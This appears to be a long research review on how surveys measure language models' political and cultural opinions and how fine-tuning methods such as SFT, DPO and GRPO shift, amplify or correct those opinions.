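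On average, the models rated the world lower than people did on all four scales. The gap was widest for "alive", the view that the world has intentions and is not just a mechanism. Claude Opus 5 was an exception on the other three scales, where it came close to the human average. Llama's scores fell after fine-tuning. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that training a model to anticipate harm in users' requests may lead it to describe the world as more dangerous, but they did not test this. Their human sample was self-selected and mostly American, so other populations might be closer to the models.

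The longer survey has no human norms, but it shows how much the models have in common. On 53 of the 119 positions, all eight models agreed every time, either always choosing the position or never choosing it. For example, they all described the social and political order as unjust and favoured living in harmony with nature. Someone who consulted several companies' models for different outlooks would get the same one on these points. The models disagreed most about whether morality has a transcendent source, whether tradition is a source of knowledge, and whether the group should come before the individual. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3, both Chinese, endorsed putting the group first.

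Lopez-Sola and colleagues then changed the system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before the conversation. One-sentence identities such as "You are a philosopher" barely affected the 18-item scores but changed many answers on the longer survey. The philosopher prompt shifted answers towards the belief that reality is spiritual, and a tax accountant prompt shifted them towards accepting hierarchy. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and care for all beings shifted more than half of the 119 positions and raised the "safe" and "alive" scores. Some of this is instruction-following, since a model can repeat a description of a worldview that it has just read.

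Conversation had a similar effect, even though the prompt described no worldview. Two copies of the same model exchanged 60 messages under a prompt that told them to explore whatever they liked. Afterwards, all four scores on the short survey rose towards the human average. On the longer survey, the models more often endorsed moral relativism and the view that nature is conscious, and less often explained the world as a mechanism. Dialogue changed more positions than the opening prompt alone. However, each model took the longer survey after only one dialogue, so the size of these shifts is uncertain. Four of the seven models that held such conversations drifted into meditative, symbolic language, which may explain part of the change. A survey taken at the start of a conversation may therefore be a poor guide to a model's outlook 60 messages later.

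### The case against trusting the scores

Sceptics argue that many of these scores come from the questionnaire, not the model. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 propositions and no neutral option. It places people on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed had instructed models to pick an option. Without that instruction, even the most compliant of ten models failed to pick one about a quarter of the time, and four models never picked one.

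In a sample of 100 replies that the quiz could not score, 63% gave arguments for both sides. Under Overton pluralism, that is how a model should answer a contested question. A forced-choice quiz discards such replies and records the side the model picks when it has to choose.

Small changes in wording also changed the results. Asking Mistral 7B how it "perceives" a proposition, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its score from −3.6 to −6.0 on the economic axis. Across ten nearly identical wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions. For both models, the most extreme results were farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the same quiz.

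When Röttger and colleagues asked the two models for a blog post or a speech that took a clear stance, GPT-3.5 reversed its usual quiz answer on 19 propositions and Mistral on 23, always from agreement to disagreement. Random error would have produced reversals in both directions, so the format seems to have pushed the answers one way, perhaps because models tend to tick "agree". The Swedish study may show a similar effect. On average, the five models other than Grok leaned towards supporting a third legal gender, but also towards supporting the repeal of Sweden's Gender Recognition Act.

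*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found comparable problems in five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted the average answer by more than the typical difference between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A finding that a model "thinks like" one country and not another could therefore easily be a result of how the questions were laid out.

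They also revisited a report that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. When they offered four options without a midpoint, the model showed such preferences. When they added "no preference", it chose that option in every comparison. The forced preferences could still be harmful, because a model that must rank people for some task has no neutral option either. But anyone who describes them as the model's values should say how the question was put.

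Steering also failed when Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as people from each of 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Optimising the prompts with software reduced this to 1.9 times. Part of the gap may come from comparing a model's single choices with national averages, which rarely lie at the ends of a scale. Khan and colleagues also found that a country's position on one or two cultural dimensions barely predicted its overall cultural grouping, but this was also true of the human data, so it is less informative about models in particular.

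### How far arguments move a model

In practice, models often answer questions with documents in their context, such as search results or a school's reading list. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, tested how such documents affect a model's stance. They took 107 disputed issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, rewrote the questions neutrally and supplied human-written arguments. Prompts contained arguments for one side only, three for one side and one for the other, equal numbers for both, or none. Five models answered on all the issues, and four more answered on the ten that most divided the first five.

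When given no arguments, the models often took firm positions. In 39% of model-issue pairs, at least 95% of the answers took the same side. On 21 issues, including whether schools should ban books, all five models were nearly unanimous.

Adding arguments to the prompt could completely change some positions. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on removing historic statues, but it favoured removal every time when the prompt contained only arguments for it and opposed removal 97% of the time when the prompt contained only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B always criticised the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, when the prompt contained only criticisms. When the prompt included a single argument in favour, the share of critical answers fell to 7%. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control in 83% of its answers, but it stopped refusing when the prompt contained any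 arguments, even balanced ones.

Reversals were less common overall than in these striking cases. Triedman and Shmatikov's open-mindedness score counts only changes in a model's most common answer, and the five models averaged between 5 and 7 out of 100. A high score is hard to reach, because arguments for the side a model already takes cannot reverse its answer. Still, where reversals occur, the documents supplied with a question may affect the answer more than the leanings a survey measures.

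### Patterns that survive the checks

Some results are stable despite the sceptics' evidence. Röttger and colleagues tested two models with ten different wordings, and both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass every time. On some propositions, the models never changed their answers. Triedman and Shmatikov cite work by Moore and colleagues in which large models gave consistent answers across paraphrases, languages and question formats, sometimes more consistent than people's. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) also cites evidence that models lean in the same political direction on different tests.

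Some recent studies check whether rewording the questions or reordering the options changes models' answers. Lopez-Sola and colleagues reworded all 18 items of their short survey, and the models' scores on the two versions correlated at 0.99. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly.) On the longer survey, where they shuffled the options every time, two runs of the same model gave different answers to 13% of the questions, compared with 22% for runs of two different models. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian leanings, found a correlation of 0.93 between models' scores with the options in normal and reversed order, although this fell to 0.73 when models answered in their own words.

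Answers to two wordings of a questionnaire can correlate highly and still produce different overall scores, though. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), answers to 62 items under official and reworded versions correlated at 0.92 or more in each of three languages. Yet one of the paper's main differences between languages disappeared with the reworded items. GPT-3.5 had scored 2.1 points further right on economics in one language than in another, and the difference became −0.03. Small shifts on many items can add up even when the broad pattern of answers stays the same.

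Model size explains part of the disagreement. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which used a small model, found that reversing the options moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) summarises tests by Rupprecht and colleagues in which larger models were generally more robust, but every model remained sensitive to paraphrase and option order. The evidence therefore supports statements about which way a model's views lean, if several wordings and formats give the same result, but it rarely supports claims about the model's exact position or its view on a single question.

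*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's repeated choices fit several underlying rankings better than one. If so, some of the remaining variation may come from the model switching between outlooks that are each fairly coherent. That would be useful for pluralism, because training could make those outlooks available on request.

### Answering as a member of a group

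Many surveys ask the model to answer as someone else, which tests steerable pluralism. The Anthropic model in GlobalOpinionQA gave a stereotyped answer when asked how a Russian would respond to a question about sex between unmarried adults. About 31% of Russians consider it morally unacceptable, and 42% consider it morally acceptable. The model chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time by default and 74% of the time with the Russian prompt. With that prompt, it gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%.

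Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured this kind of caricature in four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They calculated how much of the variation in answers a group label explains. Suppose two parties are the same size, and 55% of one and 45% of the other trust banks. Party then explains only 1% of the variation. If a model instead has 95% of one party and 5% of the other trusting banks, party explains 81%. In the real American data, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, compared with up to 67% in the models' answers.

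The exaggeration appeared for nearly every combination of question and group, and larger models were no better. The models also predicted individuals' answers poorly. On American questions they at best tied with a baseline table of the most common answer for each demographic profile, and on the World Values Survey they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than that baseline. Chen and colleagues tested only prompts that listed demographic facts, so richer descriptions of a person might work better.

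Caricature of this kind also flattens a group, because exaggerating the difference between two parties leaves less room for disagreement within each. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) attributes the flattening to training losses such as cross-entropy, which it describes as rewarding the more likely answer. That explanation is incomplete, since cross-entropy is lowest when a model reproduces the full distribution of answers in its data. The paper also observes that people outside a group may mention its identity in writing as often as its members do, and this may matter more. A model that learns what follows the words "as a Muslim woman" may be learning partly from people who are not Muslim women.

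Models can also portray groups as too similar. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' portraits of different countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale, unlike the real data. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) had a model generate claims for people with varied profiles, and for half of the questions the claims expressed a single view regardless of the profile. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, shows that a model can agree well with people on average without linking its answers to different questions as people do. A worldview consists largely of such links, for example between someone's belief in God and their view of euthanasia, so even correct percentages on every question would not fully capture it.

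Models are often better at describing a group than at answering as its members would. Meister and colleagues compared the methods using political, cross-national and book-preference questions. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real group's answers, where lower is better.

| Model | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
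| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

All three models' option probabilities did worse than giving every option the same share, which would have scored 0.36. With only thirty answers, even a perfect sampler would have scored about 0.12, so the small sample accounts for part of the scores in the middle column. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same gap in most newer general-purpose models. Models trained on data about human behaviour tended to show the opposite pattern, reproducing distributions better than they described them, so the gap is avoidable.

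Liu and colleagues propose averaging the stated percentages and the option probabilities, weighted to keep the model's most likely answer ranked first. This raised agreement with the model's most likely answer from 72% to 96%, but the distance from human opinion also rose, from 0.29 to 0.34. The average describes the model more fairly, but it doesn't change the answers users receive.

The right reading to trust depends on the model's purpose. A tutor explaining what Russians think about marriage needs to know how common each view is, which stated percentages test, while a model that stands in for survey respondents has to produce answers in the right proportions. Neither reading can show whether the model would explain an Orthodox believer's reasons in a way the believer would accept, because neither includes reasons. Questionnaires are more dependable for comparing the same model before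 and after a change in its fine-tuning data. If researchers use the same varied wordings and option orders both times, many of the distortions should affect both scores.

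## Fine-tuning experiments: how the mix of opinions shapes the model

To find out what fine-tuning data does to a model's opinions, researchers can build the data themselves, change only the mix of opinions in it, and give every resulting model the same questionnaire. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences*, did this with two groups' answers at a time. (The team includes all three authors of *Speak vs. Know*.)

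### Eleven mixtures of two groups' answers

The questions came from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew surveys of Americans. Liu and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with no education beyond high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the middle of the scale. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They used half of each set for training data and the other half to test the models.

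A hundred questions are too few to train on, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to produce 25 rewordings of each, five by paraphrase and twenty by swapping in synonyms. They kept the original wordings for testing. For political party, this gave 2,500 training examples, which they labelled in eleven ways. The share of examples labelled with the Democrats' most common answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and the rest were labelled with the Republicans' most common answer.

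They trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) using five sequences of training methods. Every sequence began with SFT, because the base models could not yet answer a questionnaire and picked the first option almost every time. One sequence stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question, here eight, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

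Each method used the mixture differently. In SFT, the mixture set how often each group's answer was the target, and in DPO, how often it was the preferred answer in the pair. In GRPO, the scorer drew one group's answer at random, in proportion to the mixture, and rewarded the responses that matched it. The stages before the last one used balanced data, except in experiments on a model's training history.

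They scored each model by counting the questions on which its top answer matched one group (n₁) or the other (n₂):

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means that the model matched both groups equally often. Amplification is the extra distance from 0.5 that the model shows compared with its data. If p is the share of the data that carries group 1's answers, then

amplification = agreement − p, when p is above 0.5

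amplification = p − agreement, when p is below 0.5

For example, Llama scored 0.72 after SFT on data that was 60% Democratic, so it gave the Democrats' answer on about 72 of the 100 covered questions. Its amplification was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. The table averages amplification over the eight uneven mixtures from 10% to 90%, and then over the nine combinations of model and type of group. The highest possible average over the eight mixtures is 0.25. Confidence ranges from 0, when the model assigns every option the same probability, to 1, when it assigns all the probability to one option.

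| Training sequence | Amplification, covered questions | Range over the nine combinations | Amplification, uncovered questions | Confidence after balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.15 | 0.13 to 0.17 | −0.05 | below 0.25 |
| SFT, DPO | 0.17 | 0.14 to 0.18 | −0.07 | about 0.7 |
| SFT, GRPO | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.15 | −0.08 | about 0.5 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.08 | −0.10 | above 0.9 |
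| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.13 | −0.06 to 0.18 | −0.09 | nearly 0.8 |

On covered questions, the models were more one-sided than their data in 44 of the 45 cases. On uncovered questions they still moved towards the group that dominated the data, but by less than the data's own imbalance, and the effect levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers. Training on one set of political questions therefore changes answers to other political questions too. (Effects on unrelated topics are a separate matter.)

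Liu and colleagues also found amplification when they changed the random seed, trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, or started from models that companies had already fine-tuned. Adding exam questions to the data reduced the amplification only slightly, even with five exam questions for every opinion question. So a developer can't count on a large amount of neutral data to dilute a lopsided set of opinions.

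### How much of the amplification is real

Part of the amplification arises because the score records only the model's most probable answer. Suppose 15 of the 25 wordings of every question are labelled with the Democrats' answer and ten with the Republicans'. A model that learned this perfectly would give the Democrats' answer 60% of the time on each question, as distributional pluralism requires. But its most probable answer would be the Democrats' on every question, so its agreement score would be 1 and its amplification 0.4, the maximum. If the labels were instead assigned to the wordings at random, the Republicans would have the majority on some questions by chance, and a perfect learner would score about 0.85, still above Llama's 0.72.

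To address this problem, Liu and colleagues computed a second score from the full distributions of answers. Amplification fell for all five sequences, most of all for SFT, but remained positive on average. The second score also has a weakness, because it compares the model with the two groups' actual answers, which were often similar. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose an answer. If a model gives that answer 60% of the time, it lies beyond the Democrats, and the second score, like the first, is 1 even if the model is faithfully copying a 60/40 data set.

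The confidence figures are better evidence. After balanced data, every sequence produced models with agreement near 0.5, but their confidence differs. The SFT model has low confidence on each question, so someone who asked the same question repeatedly would get both groups' answers. After SFT, DPO and GRPO, the model confidently gives the Democrats' answer on about half of the questions and the Republicans' on the rest, so the same person would get one side's answer every time. The sequence with the lowest amplification score therefore removed the most disagreement within each question, a loss that the theory of preference training predicts.

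The multiple-choice format causes a further problem. When Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order, the effect of the mixture mostly reversed too, so models trained on largely Democratic data tended to match the Republicans. The models had apparently learned to answer a given question with "2", whatever "2" stood for. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, much more after DPO or GRPO than after SFT alone. These results make it doubtful that the models acquired anything like a political outlook. The problem matters less for comparing training methods, because how SFT, DPO and GRPO handle two conflicting labels doesn't depend on what the labels mean.

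### Reasoning and the order of training

In another version of the experiment, the models reasoned before they answered. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote 60 to 120 words of reasoning to support each group's answer, and in GRPO the models wrote their own. Agreement rose roughly in line with the data, with little or no amplification. On questions the data didn't cover, the mixture had a weaker effect than before.

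This looks encouraging for pluralism, but the models' confidence in their final answers stayed near 1 at every mixture. Liu and colleagues measured that confidence after a single piece of reasoning, generated by choosing the most probable word at each step. Sampling the reasoning several times, which the experiment did not do, might lead to different answers, in which case the disagreement would still be present in the reasoning.

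The order of the two methods also matters. GRPO after DPO left little amplification, while DPO after GRPO left about three times as much. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because of how GRPO grades answers. It subtracts the average reward of the eight answers from each answer's reward and divides by their standard deviation. If six of the eight match the rewarded answer and earn 1 each, the average is 0.75. The matching answers then get a grade of +0.58 and the other two get −1.73. If all eight are the same, every grade is close to zero and the model learns almost nothing. DPO makes a model confident, so most sets of eight would be nearly uniform by the time GRPO begins. DPO doesn't need the model's answers to vary, because it trains on pairs that someone has already written.

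### Undoing a lean

A developer who finds that a model favours one group might train it further on balanced data, but whether this works depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues used SFT to make eleven versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT brought all eleven to 0.5, in each case with data that was between 40% and 60% Democratic. When the second round used DPO on balanced data instead, the models stayed close to where they had started.

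The two loss functions explain the difference. The SFT loss is lowest when the model's split matches the data's, wherever the model began. The DPO loss depends only on how far the model has moved from the frozen copy made when DPO began. Let m be β times the change in the log-odds of answer A against answer B since then. A pair that prefers A contributes −ln σ(m) to the loss and a pair that prefers B contributes −ln σ(−m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). With equal numbers of both, the average loss is

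−½ ln σ(m) − ½ ln σ(−m)

The derivative of the loss is σ(m) − ½, which is zero only when m is zero. The loss is therefore lowest when the model doesn't change, so balanced DPO data preserves any lean the model already has. A model that gives A 99% of the time before training still does so afterwards.

Removing the lean requires most of the pairs to favour the other side, and the formula for the optimum gives the share needed. With β at 0.1, the value in this experiment, a model that starts out favouring one side 99 to 1 needs about 61% opposing pairs to reach an even split. One that starts at 999 to 1 needs about 67%. The experimental results are close to these figures. A version of Llama trained only on Republican answers reached balance when 70% of the DPO pairs favoured the Democrats' answer. A version trained only on Democratic answers still leaned Democratic when 60% of the pairs favoured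 the Republicans' answer, but leaned Republican at 70%.

GRPO failed completely on the version trained only on Republican answers, which stayed Republican even when the scorer rewarded only Democratic ones. SFT had removed the Democrats' answer, so all eight responses would score zero and GRPO would have no difference in scores to learn from.

Sequences with both DPO and GRPO were also hard to correct. When DPO came before GRPO, four of the eleven Llama versions, five of the Qwen versions and eight of the OLMo versions could not reach balance under any final mixture. When GRPO came first, the same was true of three Llama versions, seven Qwen versions and no OLMo versions. It is therefore probably easier to balance the opinions in the SFT data than to correct the model after several later stages.

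Even a successful correction may be easy to reverse, and the questionnaire score alone would not show how easily a model's answers can be changed. Liu and colleagues took models that favoured Democrats after two stages and undid half of what the last stage had changed. This switched 59% of the Democratic answers to the Republican one in models whose first stage had favoured Republicans, but only 1% in models whose stages had both favoured Democrats. Balanced models were the easiest to sway with a prompt. When a prompt overrode the question and named the other side's option, models that had been balanced throughout two stages switched 58% of the relevant answers, compared with 14% for models that had favoured Democrats throughout.

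### The stances in ordinary fine-tuning data

Developers rarely train a model on survey answers. Most fine-tuning data is meant to teach it to follow instructions, and any opinions in the data are there by accident. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters during SFT on two popular data sets of this kind. WildChat contains real people's conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples.

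The models answered in free text, which avoids the trouble with option numbers. At intervals during training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics and sampled five answers per question. GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

Both data sets changed the models' stances, often early in training. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed that share but raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. The effects differed because 72% of the WildChat examples that touched on the test topics were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

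A "neutral" response can either refuse to discuss a question or set out several sides of it. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced. A model trained on WildChat would look even-handed on a graph of stances while often declining to present any view, which is a failure of Overton pluralism. Anyone who selects data for balance has to separate refusals from balanced responses.

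The researchers then trained the models further on two common preference data sets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, and many were, but on climate action UltraFeedback raised support by 20 points with one method and 27 with another, which is fairly close to the effect of SFT. They explain the small changes by saying that the preferred and rejected answers in these data sets differ mostly in style and length and take much the same stance. They call the difference in stance between the two answers the value gap.

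To test this, they had a large Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then used PPO, DPO and SimPO to train models to prefer either the supporting or the opposing answers. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the classic form of RLHF, uses a reward model and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) resembles DPO but doesn't use a frozen copy of the starting model, and its training signal fades once the model favours the preferred answer by a set margin. The table gives the change in the preferred stance, in percentage points, for the smaller Llama after SFT on WildChat.

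| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Death penalty, support | 0 | +30 | −1 |
| Death penalty, oppose | +14 | +81 | −1 |

DPO changed the model's stance greatly when the value gap was wide. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the model already leans towards but only partly instils one it doesn't. That conclusion fits the results for immigration better than those for abortion, where opposition rose by 90 points. They also report that a smaller β kept DPO models closer to their starting point, the opposite of what the formula for DPO's optimum implies. The formula assumes that training has fully converged, and these runs may not have converged.

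PPO hardly changed this model. The penalty is a likely reason, since weakening it allowed larger changes. But when the same Llama model had been trained on Alpaca first, PPO raised its opposition to immigration by 37 points and its opposition to progressive economic policy by 54. *Value Drifts* reports identical changes for the Alpaca-trained Qwen model, which looks like a copying error, so the evidence for these larger changes may come from only one model.

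Together with the eleven-mixture experiment, these results suggest that preference optimisation changes a model's opinions only when the two answers in a pair disagree. The answers in Liu and colleagues' pairs always disagreed, but those in ordinary preference data seldom do. Neither study paired a balanced answer with a one-sided one, so neither shows how well DPO would teach a model to present several views.

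All these models are small, and larger ones might behave differently, but one finding from much larger models is consistent with their results. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2026) applied only the SFT stage to the base versions of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models scored much like the finished products on a range of safety tests. Safety behaviour isn't the same as opinion, but it would be surprising if SFT largely determined one and had little influence on the other.

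### Opinions carried by answers about other things

Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one, which is called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether the larger model's opinions pass to the smaller one when the training data contains no opinion questions. They took pairs of Llama 3.1 8B models that leaned towards opposite groups, and had each model answer 5,000 questions from one of three sources: fill-in-the-blank sentences, exam questions and mathematical word problems. They then trained small models on those answers and tested the small models with the opinion questionnaire.

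Students of opposite teachers differed, on average, in the same direction as their teachers. This held for all three sources of questions, all three students and every training sequence. On covered questions, the teachers' agreement scores differed by 63 points, but the students' differed by only 1.5 to 5.6 points, at most about a tenth as much. With 52 to 100 questions in a test, the students' gap amounts to a few answers.

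Option numbers may explain some of the transfer. On the fill-in-the-blank sentences, the correct answer was "1" about half of the time, but the teachers chose "1" from 13% to 95% of the time. Evangelicals' most common answer had the higher option number on 67% of the covered religion questions, so a student that only copied a habit of choosing "2" would look more evangelical. Option numbers can't be the whole explanation, because students trained on lettered exam answers and on free-text mathematical answers also showed a gap.

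Someone who reads through a data set looking for opinions may not find everything in it that affects the model's opinions. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports a similar problem with Gemini: removing SFT examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. For worldviews, it is safer to test the teacher model before using its answers, and to give the student model the same questionnaire before and after training. An effect of two or three points would still be easy to miss, but perhaps not worth much effort to remove.

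### Correcting the groups a model matches worst

Experiments with only two groups can't show how correcting a model for one group affects all the others. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) looked at 63 demographic profiles from the World Values Survey, each combining a country (China, Slovakia or the United States) with a sex, an age band and a level of education. They asked each model to answer a single question 100 times as a person with each profile, rating how important God is in their life from 1 to 10. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and those of real respondents, divided by nine so that it runs from 0 to 1.

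They then tried to improve two of the models, the Polish Bielik 11B and the Chinese Qwen3 4B. For each, they picked the five profiles that the model clearly matched worst and trained it on those people's answers to other survey questions, leaving out everything about religion. The training used 1,180 pairs for Bielik and 1,003 for Qwen, and took less than 15 minutes per model.

Bielik's five worst profiles were all American. Before training, it tended to answer "5" for them, while the largest group of real respondents answered "10". Training reduced the distance for all five, by 16.8% on average. The average distance across the 58 untargeted profiles barely changed. Judged by that average alone, the correction would look like a success, but the results for individual countries were very different.

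| Profiles in Bielik | Average change in distance | Closer to real respondents | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 targeted American | −16.8% | 5 | 0 |
| 12 other American | +6.3% | 6 | 6 |
| 23 Slovak | −10.4% | 20 | 3 |
| 23 Chinese | +50.2% | 3 | 20 |

The five worst-matched profiles were now all of Chinese people aged 50 or over. The largest distance had also grown, from 0.365 (American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education) to 0.439 (Chinese men over 65 with little education).

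Czolgowski and Iyasele say Bielik learned patterns in how Americans answer surveys, but they also observe that training raised its answers for nearly everyone. The upward shift explains more of the table. It would improve the match with Slovak respondents, who are about as religious as Americans, and worsen the match with Chinese respondents, about half of whom answer "1". If Bielik had learned something particular to Americans, the other American profiles should have improved more than the Slovak ones, but on average they didn't improve at all.

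The method backfired in Qwen. The five profiles it matched worst were all Chinese, and after training on Chinese answers it was further from four of them and closer to most American profiles. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that the smaller model lacked the capacity to learn the correction, or that its earlier preference training interfered. But the two models also differed in their training pairs and in how wrong they were at the start, so the cause is unclear. Both results also come from one test question and one prompt wording, so they may not hold for politics or family life.

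The training data limited what any model could learn, because each pair gave only a group's most common answer and SFT trained the model to give that answer every time. On the question about God, the most common answer among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education was "10", but only 37% of them gave it. A model that always answered "10" would leave out the other 63%.

Liu and colleagues represented their groups in the same way, which made two similar populations look like opponents. This simplification is reasonable in a controlled experiment because it gives every example a clear label, but using it to represent people produces caricatures. A developer could avoid this by repeating each question and dividing the answers in the proportions already found in the surveys.

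## Fine-tuning experiments: effects on other topics and on factual accuracy

Fine-tuning can make a model match the surveys on every question in the training data and still change its answers to other questions. Liu and colleagues found that training on one set of political questions changed the model's answers to another set. This can also happen between seemingly unrelated subjects. Training on opinions or new facts can also make a model less reliable about facts it could already recall.

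### From economics to criminal justice

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers. Each set covered a single subject, and most had 50 to 200 examples. The main sets used 200 technical questions on economics, such as what determines the best tax base. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote three answers to each question in dry academic prose: one from a free-market school of economics, one from a school more concerned with market failure and inequality, and a balanced textbook answer. Its instructions ruled out parties, politicians and culture-war topics. The researchers read every answer to check that an economist could defend it, and all the sets passed OpenAI's moderation screening.

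They then asked each fine-tuned model about ten other subjects, including criminal justice, health, history before 1900 and cultural taste. GPT-4.1 acted as the judge and scored every answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning), with 0.5 as neutral. For each subject,

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

so a negative shift is a move to the right. Graham and colleagues use "breadth" for the range of subjects on which the shift is statistically distinguishable from zero. The table gives the average shift over the ten subjects, with the number of such subjects in brackets.

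| Economics data | Right-leaning | Balanced | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic prose | −0.20 (10) | −0.05 (10) | +0.20 (10) |
| The same answers in a chat assistant's tone | −0.13 (10) | −0.02 (3) | +0.16 (10) |
| Business and finance advice (62 questions) | −0.13 (10) | −0.01 (1) | +0.15 (10) |

Fine-tuning on the right-leaning academic answers, which were all about economics, moved the model's answers on criminal justice by −0.32. Its answers to everyday questions about food, shopping and daily habits also shifted, mostly by less. Its answers to control questions about hobbies such as jigsaw puzzles barely changed.

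The judge came from the same family as the models it scored, which is a weak point, so Graham and colleagues had three other models score the same answers. The shifts in their scores correlated with the original shifts at 0.98 or more. In another check, the models being tested chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of 159 questions. The original GPT-4.1 chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, the model trained on right-leaning economics 42%, and the one trained on left-leaning economics 86%. These figures average over both orders of the options. If the right-leaning option had always come first, the drop from right-leaning training would have looked like 38 points instead of 27, because that training also strengthened the model's preference for the first option.

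The effect doesn't depend on text written by a model. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pages from conservative and libertarian think tanks moved GPT-4.1 by −0.07, and pages from left-leaning ones moved it by +0.11. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model, where the economics sets produced shifts of −0.04 and +0.09.

Training on musical taste had a similar effect. One set of 100 short answers expressed a preference for country music, and a counterpart set expressed a preference for hip-hop, pop and indie. After training on the country set, GPT-4.1 moved from the far left-libertarian corner of the Political Compass to its right-authoritarian quarter. On a German voting-advice quiz, its closest party changed from the Greens to the AfD, the furthest-right party in parliament. The model took the same quizzes before and after training, and the researchers presented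 the compass options in both orders. A few of the training answers expressed more than taste. For example, one recommended country classics for children partly because the lyrics were clean.

### Balanced, accurate and ordinary data

The balanced economics answers moved the model to the right on all ten subjects. Graham and colleagues take this to mean that balanced economics still has right-leaning implications. A more favourable reading is that the data made the model more moderate. GPT-4.1 started at about 0.58, to the left of the judge's neutral point, and the balanced data brought it to about 0.53. The balanced set moved Gemma from 0.58 to 0.52, further right than the right-leaning set did. On the Pew questions in OpinionQA, the balanced data brought GPT-4.1's answers closer to those of both Democrats and Republicans. Either way, the effect of balanced text depends on where the model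 starts.

The researchers also wrote 85 prompts to draw out hard-right views and 85 to draw out hard-left ones, and had the judge score how extreme the answers were, from 0 to 1. On the hard-right prompts, the balanced economics data raised the score from 0.09 to 0.28, as much as the right-leaning data did. This counts against the favourable reading, though in a rerun with more samples the balanced model scored between the original and the right-leaning one. The judge's instructions were to score answers that gave "both sides" to bigotry as partly extreme, so some of the rise may be false balance carried over from the even-handed answers about taxes.

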